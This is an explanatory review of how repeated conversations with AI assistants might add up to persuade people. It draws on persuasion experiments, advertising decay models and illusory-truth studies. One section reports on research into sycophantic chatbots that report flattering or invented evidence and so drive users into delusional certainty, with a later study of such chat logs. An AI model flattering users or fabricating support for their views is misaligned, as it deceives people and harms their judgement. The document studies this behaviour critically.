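# Cumulative Influence from Repeated Conversations with AI, and What Single-Session Studies Can Show

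## What a one-session study of AI influence measures

Conversations with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can change what a person thinks. Psychologists and political scientists have measured this change mostly in single conversations. In a typical study, a participant answers a survey, talks to a chatbot for about ten minutes, and answers the survey again. In daily life, many people return to the same assistant hundreds of times. The total change those conversations produce is their cumulative influence, and its size is still unknown. Small effects could add up, but they could also level off, fade between conversations, or give way to irritation and distrust.

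### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, used a procedure common to most of this research. They recruited British adults through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid survey participants. Each person received a random political issue, rated their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and wrote a few lines explaining the rating. A computer then randomly assigned people to a treatment or control group. The treatment group exchanged text messages with a language model that the researchers had instructed to persuade them of a fixed position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations could last from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants needed only two turns to be paid. Everyone then rated the same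 statements again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for each person's initial rating.

The control group shows how much ratings would have changed without the conversation. Suppose 1,000 people rate a plan to make buses free for students, and the treatment and control groups both start at an average of 50. After the conversation, the treatment group averages 58. The control group averages 51, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people think about it. The estimated effect of the conversation is therefore 7 points, not 8. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because, with enough people, it makes the two groups similar in age, politics, mood and even traits nobody thought to ask about, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them.

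Researchers often restate such a result in standard deviations (SD) by dividing the change by the usual spread of answers. If ratings of the bus plan typically lie about 28 points from their average, a 7-point change is 0.25 SD. Readers can then compare a study that used a 100-point scale with one that used a five-point scale.

People who drop out partway through an experiment can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. In the 2025 experiments, between 2 and 4 percent of participants left after assignment without giving a final rating, and the rate differed somewhat between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analyses assuming that these people had not changed their minds at all, and the main results held.

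Studies of repetition borrow the word *dose* from medicine. A dose is one exposure to an attempt at influence, which here means one whole conversation, so the 7 points in the example are a single-dose estimate. *Decay* means that the effect fades after the exposure ends, for instance from 7 points to 3 over a month with no further mention of buses. *Accumulation* means that the total effect grows as doses are added, whether quickly or slowly. *Compounding* means that each dose adds more than the one before. *Saturation* means that further doses add almost nothing. *Wear-out* means that the total falls after too many repetitions, through boredom, distrust or resistance. The invented totals below, in points, all begin with the same first conversation.

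| Pattern | 1 dose | 2 doses | 3 doses | 4 doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation at an even rate | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Compounding | 7 | 15 | 24 | 34 |
| Saturation | 7 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Wear-out | 7 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

Each row is a dose-response curve, which plots the total effect against the number of doses. A one-session experiment measures only the first column, which is the same in all four rows.

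### How large the effect of one conversation is

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707 political issues and 19 language models. They produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Persuasive conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people about 3 points further than reading a 200-word persuasive message it had written.

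The researchers also randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Votes appear harder to change than opinions on single policies, at least in the United States. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports experiments run around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Americans who heard the case for Kamala Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who heard the case for Donald Trump. Hearing the case for Trump instead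 raised stated support for him by 2.2 points. The corresponding gaps were 8.4 and 9.8 points for the two Canadian candidates, and 9.5 and 6.3 points for the two Polish ones.

These gaps are wider than the effect of either conversation alone, because the comparison group had been pushed the other way. When Lin and colleagues compared American participants' answers before and after the conversation, support rose by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. The outcome is also a stated intention, recorded right after the conversation, and no one checked how participants actually voted.

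Newer models have persuaded people more than real campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people. In one of them, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition, others watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video on the same side, and a placebo group watched something unrelated to politics. The chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5. But participants received much more material from the chatbot than from the video, since the median conversation had seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot. The 20 points also can't be compared directly with the 9.4 points in the British experiments, because the first is an increase in the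 share of supporters and the second is an average shift along a scale.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far of AI's persuasiveness against that of people. It paired 6,923 participants with AI models, ordinary members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters or professional canvassers, for a total of 18,978 conversations. The control group talked to an AI about something other than politics, so simply chatting with a machine cannot explain the effect. In the first two of the four experiments, AI moved opinion by 13.9 points. The debaters moved it by 6 points less than the AI, and still by 4.1 points less after coaching that included practice against the AI that had outperformed them. In the third experiment, the canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000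 conversations in their careers, moved opinion by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI.

In a fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Participants in the 2026 experiments did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. Those in the two large 2025 studies knew, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The effects were sizeable in both cases, so they don't seem to depend on people mistaking a chatbot for a human.

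One comparison from 2026 bears on repetition, though only within a single conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. By rough arithmetic, a conversation with a dozen claims had an effect of nearly 10 points, and two dozen more claims added about 4. This looks like diminishing returns, but the limit also changed the pace and length of the messages, and a second conversation a week later may not have the same effect as extending the first.

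### What a follow-up survey adds

Most of these figures measure people's opinions minutes after someone has argued for a position. To find out how much of the effect lasts, researchers ask the same people the same questions later, with no further conversation in between. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues did this one month after the first of their three studies, with participants who had talked to GPT-4o or read a message it wrote. Their 2026 follow-up came 5 to 10 months after the conversation, with a median of 10.

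| Dose | Effect at once (points) | Effect later (points) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: GPT-4o conversation, 10 issues | 8.8 | 3.2 after 1 month | 36% |
| 2025: GPT-4o conversation, wider set of issues | 9.0 | 3.8 after 1 month | 42% |
| 2025: 200-word message | 6.1 | 3.0 after 1 month | 50% |
| 2026: AI conversation | 12.9 | 1.9 after 5–10 months | 14% |
| 2026: conversation with a human persuader | 7.3 | 0.4 after 5–10 months | 5% |

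So a single conversation has a small lasting effect. The 2026 figure of 1.9 points has a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' figure of 0.4 is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they found no effect of the earlier conversation on how much participants donated.

If an effect lost 60 percent of what remained every month, about 1 percent would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 2026 follow-up found far more, 14 percent, which suggests that most of the loss comes early and that some of the effect then persists. This comparison is only suggestive because it combines results from different models, issues and people. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not preregister the 2026 follow-up, although they had preregistered the experiments.

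Straight after exposure, conversation had a clearly larger effect than the written message, but a month later its lead had shrunk to about 0.2 points (see the row for the written message). Although the estimate for the message is imprecise (1.5 to 4.5 points), the narrowing was statistically significant. Which format looks stronger can therefore depend on when researchers measure the effect, so extrapolating from an immediate result is risky. For a person who meets the same argument every few weeks, the lasting effect may matter more than the immediate one.

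A follow-up measures how the effect of one conversation fades in people who then go without another, so it can't show the effect of repeated conversations. Participants in the 2026 experiments held 2.7 conversations each on average, but within any one experiment each conversation was about a different issue, and people chose how often to come back. Those who returned may have differed from those who didn't in ways that also affect how easily they change their minds. To measure the effect of repetition, researchers would have to randomly assign how many conversations each person has on one subject, just as they randomly assigned the conversation itself.

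### Why the estimate could be too low or too high

One could argue that a single-session estimate either overstates or understates how much a year of using an assistant changes a person's opinions.

The argument for correcting it upwards starts with the part of the effect that lasts. If 3 points remain after the first month, a second conversation might add to them, and regular conversations might keep the effect from fading at all. Hackenburg and colleagues end their 2026 paper by calling for tests of whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effects they found. They also note that, across digital content in general, people differ far more in how much they see than messages differ in how persuasive they are. If the same is true of conversations with AI, the number of conversations could matter more than how persuasive each one is, and a one-session study would leave out the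 larger source of variation.

A one-session study may overstate AI's influence in everyday use, because participants were paid, had agreed to take part, and sat through a long, fact-heavy argument about a policy they had not chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would keep up such demanding political discussions outside a survey, given how little attention most people pay to politics. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that carried out the research with several universities, repeats this doubt in its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*. The models in these experiments were also instructed to persuade, whereas a person who asks an assistant for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula may encounter no attempt at persuasion.

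The effect could shrink further if people learn to discount arguments they recognise as machine-made, although Hackenburg and colleagues note in 2026 that labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far been found to make them less persuasive. Rival persuaders might also cancel each other out, since a voter in an election year hears from both sides, while participants in the experiments heard from only one. And where a conversation with an AI replaces a leaflet, a canvasser or a talk with a friend, its net effect is the difference between its influence and the influence of what it replaced.

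## Models of repeated influence and why one session cannot choose between them

To estimate the effect of a year of conversations from the effect of one, a researcher needs a rule for combining the effect of each new conversation with what remains of the earlier effects. Marketing researchers have written such rules since the 1950s, because advertisers show people the same message week after week and want to know how much effect the next showing will have. These rules apply to conversations with AI with little change.

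The comparison below uses an invented case in which a person talks to an assistant about the same subject once a day for 300 days. The first conversation moves the person's opinion by 2 points on a 100-point scale. This is well below the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025, because everyday use presumably involves less deliberate persuasion. In the formulas, β (beta) is the effect of the first conversation (β = 2 throughout), A is the total effect, and n is the number of conversations so far.

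### Formulas that agree on the first dose

Under straight addition, A(n) = βn. Each conversation adds 2 points and nothing fades, so 300 conversations would add 600 points. An opinion can't move that far on a 100-point scale, so the rule can hold only for a limited number of conversations, if it holds at all.

The usual way to include fading is this equation:

A(t) = λA(t−1) + βx(t)

Here t counts days, and x(t) is 1 on a day with a conversation and 0 on a day without one. λ (lambda) is the share of yesterday's total that survives until today. Suppose the effect has a half-life of one day, so λ = 0.5. The first conversation brings the total to 2. By the next day 1 point is left, and the second conversation brings the total to 3. The third brings it to 3.5, the fourth to 3.75, and later ones closer to 4. The total stops growing when the amount that fades between conversations equals the amount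 a new conversation adds. This steady state is A = β/(1−λ), which is 2/0.5, or 4 points, when λ = 0.5. With a half-life of 30 days, λ is about 0.977 and the steady state is about 88 points.

Marketing researchers call this running total *adstock*, short for advertising stock. *When Predictive Fit Misleads* (Chen and Lim, 2026) uses the same recursion for weekly advertising budgets, starting the stock at zero. *Your MMM is Broken* (Dew, Padilla and Shchetkina, 2024) dates an equivalent equation to 1954. In that equation, this week's sales depend on this week's advertising plus a fixed fraction of last week's sales. Some versions rescale the weights. In *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments* (2026), €1,000 of spending always produces €1,000 of adstock in total, and the decay rate determines only how that amount is spread over the weeks. Slower decay doesn't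 produce a larger total under that convention, so the same λ can mean different things in different papers.

The total effect depends on how often the conversations happen as well as how long each one's effect lasts. With a 30-day half-life, the total levels off near 88 points for daily conversations, near 13 for weekly ones and at 4 for monthly ones. With a one-day half-life, weekly conversations never raise the total much above the initial 2 points, because almost all of each conversation's effect fades before the next one.

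In the decay model, each conversation adds 2 points, however many came before. In other models, later conversations add less. One example is a logarithmic curve, A(n) = β·log₂(1+n). With β = 2, it gives 2 points after one conversation, 4 after three, 6 after seven and 8 after fifteen, so each further 2 points takes twice as many conversations as the previous 2. The curve never stops rising, but it reaches only 16.5 points after 300 conversations. Some laboratory experiments that repeat a claim to participants have found curves of roughly this shape.

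A ceiling does stop the growth. If conversations on this subject can move the person's opinion by at most 3 points, and each one covers two-thirds of the remaining distance, then the total after n conversations is A(n) = 3(1 − (1/3)ⁿ). The total goes from 2 to 2.7 to 2.9, and rounds to 3.0 from the fourth conversation on. Someone might behave this way if they found the assistant's case mildly convincing and hearing it again gave them nothing new to think about.

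Advertising models often use a more flexible ceiling called the Hill function, which the physiologist A. V. Hill introduced in 1910. It multiplies the largest possible effect by zˢ/(Kˢ + zˢ), where z is the exposure so far, K is the exposure that produces half the largest effect, and s sets the shape. When s is 1 or less, each dose adds less than the one before. When s is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, so early and late doses add little and the middle ones add a lot. According to Dew and colleagues, marketing researchers assume an S-shape more often than any other because they expect an advertisement to need a minimum number of showings before it works. Suppose the largest possible effect is 50 points, s is 2, and K is just under five conversations. The first conversation still moves the person 2 points, the second adds another 5, and the total after ten is 40.

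Too much repetition can also drive a person away. A simple formula for influence that rises and then falls is A(n) = βn·e^(−(n−1)/10), where e ≈ 2.718. The total peaks at about 8 points around the tenth conversation, then falls as boredom or distrust outweighs persuasion. It is near 3 by the thirtieth conversation and practically zero long before the three-hundredth. A more extreme version would let the total go below zero, so that the person ended up further from the assistant's position than they began.

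The last possibility is feedback, in which each dose makes the next one larger. A person who has moved a little towards a view may ask friendlier questions about it, read the answers more generously, or bring the subject up more often. The simplest form is the decay equation with λ above 1. If the existing total grows by 1 percent a day and each daily conversation adds 2 points, the total passes 100 at the 41st conversation, compared with the 50th under straight addition.

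The table gives the total effect, in points, for each rule.

| Model | 1 conversation | 2 | 10 | 30 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight addition | 2 | 4.0 | 20 | 60 | 600 |
| Decay, one-day half-life | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Decay, 30-day half-life | 2 | 3.95 | 18 | 44 | 87.5 |
| Logarithmic | 2 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| Ceiling of 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 50 | 2 | 7.1 | 40 | 49 | 50 |
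| Rise and fall | 2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Feedback, 1 percent | 2 | 4.02 | 21 | 70 | 3,758 |

The impossible numbers show that cumulative change must eventually slow, since someone who starts at 50 has only 50 points left to move. But we can't infer from the scale's limit where the slowing starts, and the totals after 300 conversations that fit on the scale range from 0 to 87.5.

A study with a few sessions would rule out only some of the models. After two conversations, straight addition, slow decay and feedback differ by less than a tenth of a point. After ten, they are still within 3 points of one another, although a ceiling of 3 would be easy to spot. Slow decay is especially easy to misread in a short study. With a 30-day half-life, the total after a month is only halfway to its steady state and still climbing steadily, so a researcher who stopped there could reasonably conclude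 that the effect would keep growing all year.

### What a follow-up leaves open

A follow-up survey measures fading directly, but it may not solve the problem. Suppose the first conversation moves opinion by 2 points on the first day, and 0.8 points of that change remain on day 30. In this invented case, 40 percent of the effect remains after a month, about as much as Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025.

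If the effect fades by the same percentage every day, these two measurements imply a half-life of about 23 days, and the total effect of daily conversations levels off near 66 points.

But the same two measurements also fit a different model. Perhaps 60 percent of the effect is a passing reaction that disappears within the month, and 40 percent is a lasting change, such as a fact the person has learned. If each conversation adds a permanent 0.8 points, 300 conversations add 240. That is again impossible, because the person would reach the end of the scale after at most 125 conversations.

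In another possible model, a later conversation reminds the person of the first one and restores whatever effect has faded, but adds nothing new. The total then returns to 2 points each time and never goes higher. So one follow-up result is compatible with a long-run effect of 2 points, 66 points, or a figure beyond the scale's maximum.

A larger sample would measure the 2 points and the 0.8 points more precisely, but it couldn't distinguish the three models, because they all predict those two numbers. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A second conversation a month after the first would rule out some of the models. It would bring the total back to 2 points if conversations only refresh each other, and to 2.8 if they add up. Steady fading and a permanent residue both predict 2.8, and their predictions differ only at a third conversation another month later, when steady fading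 gives 3.1 points and the residue gives 3.6. A study would need a very large sample to detect that half-point difference.

More follow-ups after a single dose can rule out some kinds of fading. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), a study of partisan news, describes earlier work by Coppock and colleagues in which a message's effect fell by about half over ten days and then held at that level for up to a month. If the effect had kept halving every ten days, only an eighth would have remained after 30 days, so the pattern looks much more like a lasting residue. The pattern still doesn't show what a second message would have done, which is why Baum and colleagues treat persistence and accumulation as separate questions.

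Advertisers' experience gives reason for caution about skipping the experiments and fitting the models to long records of ordinary use, such as a year of chat logs combined with monthly surveys. Advertisers have tried the equivalent for decades with *marketing mix models*, which combine adstock with a saturation curve and are fitted to years of spending and sales figures.

Chen and Lim simulated four years of weekly sales at eight shops with six kinds of advertising, so they knew the true return on every dollar. They then fitted several models to the first three years and tested them on the fourth. In one example, two models with different saturation curves each explained 99.5 percent of the variation in sales, differing by only 0.003 percentage points. The model that fitted slightly better misestimated the return on advertising by 18.4 percent on average, compared with 12.2 percent for the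 other. Chen and Lim chose this example as a typical case of disagreement. The best-fitting model was the wrong choice in 32 of the 160 simulations in that set. With noisier sales figures, it was the right choice only about half the time, and when every candidate had the wrong formula for carryover, about a third of the time. Chen and Lim, who are both affiliated with the advertising measurement firm Measured, recommend choosing between models by comparing them with experiments, provided the experiments are precise.

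Dew and colleagues showed that an effect that changes over time can be mistaken for diminishing returns, a confusion that may matter even more for AI. They generated data in which every advertising dollar spent in a given week had the same effect, but that effect rose and fell over time. The plot of sales against spending looked just like a curve with diminishing returns, and a model with diminishing returns fitted the data well. The two explanations make different predictions only when the company changes its spending pattern. Chat logs could be ambiguous in a similar way. If an assistant influences its users less in October than it did in March, the users may have reached saturation, or the company may have released a new version that argues less. Dew and colleagues recommend varying the spending on purpose, which for AI would mean assigning different people different numbers of conversations.

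### People who have heard it before

The first conversation in a study is rarely the person's first exposure to the subject, although the discussion so far has assumed it is. Participants in a persuasion experiment have usually read about the issue, argued about it with relatives and perhaps asked an AI about it the week before.

In *The Logic of the Survey Experiment Reexamined* (2007), the political scientists Brian Gaines, James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk explain that if people have already met a message in ordinary life, an experiment that shows it to them again measures the effect of one more exposure. It doesn't measure the message's effect on someone who has never met it, or the combined effect of all the exposures. James Druckman and Thomas Leeper examined this problem, under the name *pretreatment*, in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012). Earlier exposure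 distorts a study in this way only if it changed people's minds and the change lasted until the study began.

Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because it makes the treatment and control groups similar on average, including in their earlier exposure. When researchers subtract one group's results from the other's, the effects of everything that happened before the study cancel out.

Under the logarithmic curve, a participant who has had 100 conversations on the subject before the study has already moved about 13.3 points. The next conversation adds 0.03 points, which almost no experiment could distinguish from zero. The researchers would correctly report that this conversation had no effect on the participant, but that result wouldn't show that such conversations don't influence people, since the earlier ones produced the 13.3-point change.

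Mixed samples create a less obvious problem. If half the participants have had no earlier conversations and the other half have had 100, the average effect is about 1 point, which describes neither group. It is half the effect on the first group and more than 30 times the effect on the second.

Pretreatment is hard to correct for because whether it shrinks the estimate depends on the curve. With a ceiling of 3, a veteran gains nothing from another conversation. In the decay model, a veteran still gains the full 2 points, because each dose adds the same amount whatever the current total. On the early, steep part of an S-curve, someone with a little experience gains more than a newcomer. A researcher who explains a small result by participants' prior exposure is therefore assuming one of the curves the study was supposed to test.

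In principle, researchers could use this dependence to test for a low ceiling, which is unlikely if heavy users of an assistant respond to one more conversation as strongly as new users do. But heavy users chose their level of use, and whatever led them to choose it could also change how they respond. Baum and colleagues predict saturation for partisan news. They expect it to have its largest effects on people who have seen little of it, and repeated exposure to add little afterwards. Comparing people who chose their own exposure can't confirm this prediction.

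### Feedback with a flattering chatbot

The growth of 1 percent a day in the table's feedback row was an assumption. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled feedback that arises from the conversation itself. They wanted to explain reports of people who became certain of outlandish ideas after long exchanges with a chatbot. Many commentators blame *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and validate their opinions. Chandra and colleagues asked whether sycophancy could mislead even a user who reasons perfectly.

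Their imaginary user wants to know which of two answers to a question is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out thinking each equally likely. The conversation proceeds in rounds, so a dose in this model is one reply and not a whole conversation. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70 percent of the time.
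2. The chatbot privately looks up two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and describes it truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever most supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
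4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

A number π (pi), between 0 and 1, sets how often the chatbot's replies are sycophantic. In the first set of simulations, the user is naive and takes every reply to be impartial.

The user thinks a piece of evidence is 1.5 times as likely to point to an answer if that answer is true (3/5 against 2/5), so each reply in favour of an answer multiplies the odds on it by 1.5, and each reply against it divides them by 1.5. One reply that vaccines are dangerous raises the user's confidence that they are from 50 to 60 percent, a second raises it to 69 percent, and twelve in a row raise it above 99 percent. Chandra and colleagues count a user who reaches 99 percent confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds as a *catastrophic delusional spiral*. They ran 10,000 simulated conversations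 at each of eleven levels of sycophancy.

With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happened. A run of misleading evidence can still cause one by bad luck, but the chance under these settings is at most 0.8 percent. The rate rose with sycophancy and was significantly above the impartial rate even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. It reached 50 percent when every reply was sycophantic. The replies then contain no information about vaccines, and the user becomes certain of one answer or the other depending on which opinion they happened to voice early on.

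The feedback in the model comes from sycophantic replies, which support the false answer more often as the user becomes more confident in it. Suppose half of the replies are sycophantic. A user who is 60 percent sure of the false answer will voice it 60 percent of the time, and a sycophantic reply will then support it. An impartial reply supports it 40 percent of the time. Overall, the next reply is equally likely to push the user towards the false answer or away from it. Above 60 percent, a push towards the false answer is more likely, and increasingly so as the user's confidence grows. Since the user starts at 50 percent, one misleading reply brings them to 60 percent and a second takes them past it. A later mathematical treatment, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), describes similar dynamics, with two stable beliefs and a critical threshold beyond which flattery strengthens whatever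 the user was inclined to think.

To check that feedback was responsible, and not just false information, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made up random claims, regardless of the user's opinion, as often as the other one flattered. It also misled some users, but significantly fewer at every rate. However confident the user became, this chatbot's next reply was never more likely than not to support the false answer, so there was no tipping point.

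They then tested two remedies. The first was to limit a sycophantic chatbot to true evidence while still letting it choose which evidence to report. Spirals became rarer but didn't disappear. A piece of evidence picked at random has a 40 percent chance of supporting the false answer, but the chance that at least one of two pieces supports it is 64 percent. A chatbot that always picks the flattering piece can therefore support a false opinion most of the time without saying anything untrue.

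The second remedy was to warn the user. The informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but must infer from the replies how sycophantic this one is. Spirals became much rarer still. They remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic. Their rate began to fall once about 60 percent of replies were sycophantic, because that much flattery is easy to detect. When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, the informed user did worse against a sycophantic chatbot that stated only truths than against one that invented evidence. They suggest that selective truth is harder to detect.

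The title's claim about ideal Bayesians needs qualifying, because the user who spirals half of the time reasons perfectly from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial. A user whose premises are right is much safer. If they begin with even odds, their chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of the false answer is at most 1 in 99, by a standard result in probability theory. The informed user begins by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, so for them this limit applies to the average over all those levels. The large effect in the model therefore depends on misplaced trust, and the effect is small for users who reason well and are suitably suspicious. Chandra and colleagues reply that a small increase still matters when a billion people use chatbots.

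The result depends heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that the chatbot is the user's only source of information, so no doctor, newspaper or friend ever moves the belief back towards the truth. The second is that the user never forgets. Each reply counts as new evidence and keeps its full weight for the rest of the conversation. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 adds a fixed amount to their logarithm, the log-odds, so the replies add up on that scale. Including decay in the model would change the result. By the steady-state formula, a user who lost more than about 9 percent of the accumulated log-odds between replies would never reach 99 percent confidence, even if every reply agreed with them.

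It therefore matters how fast such influence fades in real conversations, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimates this. The researchers collected chat logs containing 390,447 messages from 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. An AI classifier marked each message that endorsed a delusion. They then fitted a version of the decay equation that treats each marked message as a dose. Each dose has an effect on later messages that fades at a constant rate, and the effects of doses close together add up. The model estimates separate strengths and fading rates for the chatbot's influence on the person, the person's influence on the chatbot, and the influence of each on their own later messages.

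The chatbot's direct influence on the user had a half-life of 0.81 of the user's turns. At that rate, the effect of unbroken delusional replies would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of one reply rather than spiral. The user's influence on the chatbot was stronger at first but faded even faster, with a half-life of 0.46 turns. The chatbot's influence on itself lasted longest, with a half-life of 2.5 turns, and was also the largest on average once its effects had accumulated. After a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had already written. The model by Chandra and colleagues leaves this out, since its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion and not to its own earlier replies. If Mehta and colleagues are right, feedback could continue even if the user forgets quickly, because the earlier messages remain in the conversation.

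These estimates come from people who had suffered severe episodes and donated their logs to a study of harm, so they may not apply to other users. Removing the chatbot's influence on the person made the model fit significantly worse, so the chatbot's messages help predict what the person writes next. But no one assigned the chatbots' replies at random, and a third factor, such as a worsening illness, could produce the same pattern. Human raters also disagreed with the classifier on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional. Because the model measures fading in turns rather than hours, its half-lives don't show how much influence remains when the person returns the next morning.

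## Laboratory experiments that repeat a claim

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, even if nobody has given them a reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. It is one of the few kinds of influence they have measured over many doses, so it offers a way to check the curves in the previous section against real people. But in most of these experiments a dose is a few seconds spent reading one sentence, whereas in the persuasion experiments it was a whole conversation.

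### The standard test

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated the effect in 1977. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), college students rated 60 statements across three sessions, two weeks apart. The statements included truths ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and falsehoods ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). Some were repeated in later sessions, and others appeared only once. Students rated the repeated statements higher than the new ones, and repetition raised the ratings of falsehoods as much as those of truths.

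*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) describes the three phases that later experiments share. Participants first read a list of statements, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. They then wait between a few minutes and several weeks. Finally, they rate the truth of a mixed list, half of it old statements and half new. The effect is the average rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones. Researchers usually pick obscure facts, so that participants can't just recall whether a statement is true, and they vary which statements each participant sees in advance.

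The most common explanation is *processing fluency*, the ease with which a person takes in information. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and people have learned that easy sentences are often true, perhaps because they encounter most true claims more often than any particular false one. Ease can raise truth ratings even without repetition, such as when a statement appears in a readable font.

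A newer explanation, the *referential theory*, is that people judge a claim by how well its parts fit together in memory. The sentence about lithium links a metal, a property and a comparison with other metals, and rereading it strengthens those links. The two accounts are compatible, since well-connected ideas are also easier to process. But neither specifies how much a tenth reading adds to the effect of the first nine.

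Repetition also tends to make people like things more, which psychologists call the *mere exposure effect*. Few studies of illusory truth check whether repetition specifically raises truth ratings or makes people view the statement more favourably in general.

### The effect of one earlier reading

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated an average effect of g = 0.37, with a margin of error from 0.30 to 0.44. The statistic g measures the effect in SDs, with a slight adjustment for small samples, so people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by a little over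 a third of an SD.

That figure estimates the effect of one earlier exposure to a statement. Ye and colleagues excluded every study in which participants encountered a statement two or more times before rating it, and they did not compare studies by number of repetitions.

The effect of one reading fades, quickly at first and then more slowly. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, analysed data from 567 British adults who had read 64 trivia statements and sorted them by topic. The participants then rated how true statements were in four tests, held immediately and a day, a week and a month later. Each test mixed 16 of the original statements with 16 new ones, and no statement appeared in more than one test, so participants had read each old statement only once before rating it. On a seven-point scale, they rated old statements truer than new ones by an average of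 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month.

About a fifth of the effect remained after a month, still distinguishable from zero. If it had kept shrinking at the first day's rate, only about 0.01 points would have remained after a week. Hackenburg and colleagues found hints of a similar pattern in their persuasion experiments, with most of the loss coming early. Ye and colleagues found no such steady decline across studies with different delays, but those studies also differed in materials, tasks and participants. The comparison by Henderson and colleagues is more informative because the same people rated comparable statements at every delay.

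### Up to 27 repetitions

Few experiments have repeated a claim more than three times. In a 1991 experiment, Arkes, Boehm and Xu asked people to judge statements in six weekly sessions. Ratings rose from the first session to the second, but didn't change significantly from one session to the next after that. Other researchers later found that ratings kept rising up to four and nine repetitions, by a smaller amount each time.

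Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested larger numbers of repetitions. In the second of their two experiments, participants read 32 obscure facts, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, in a session of a little over an hour. Eight facts appeared once, eight 9 times, eight 18 times and eight 27 times, in random order, and participants rated how interesting they found each fact every time it appeared. A week later, they rated the truth of these facts and 32 new ones on a six-point scale. The first experiment used the same method with up to nine repetitions.

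| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating, experiment 1 (51 people) | Average truth rating, experiment 2 (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure raised the average rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together raised it by 0.61. Differences in ratings among facts seen 9, 18 and 27 times were too small to distinguish from chance.

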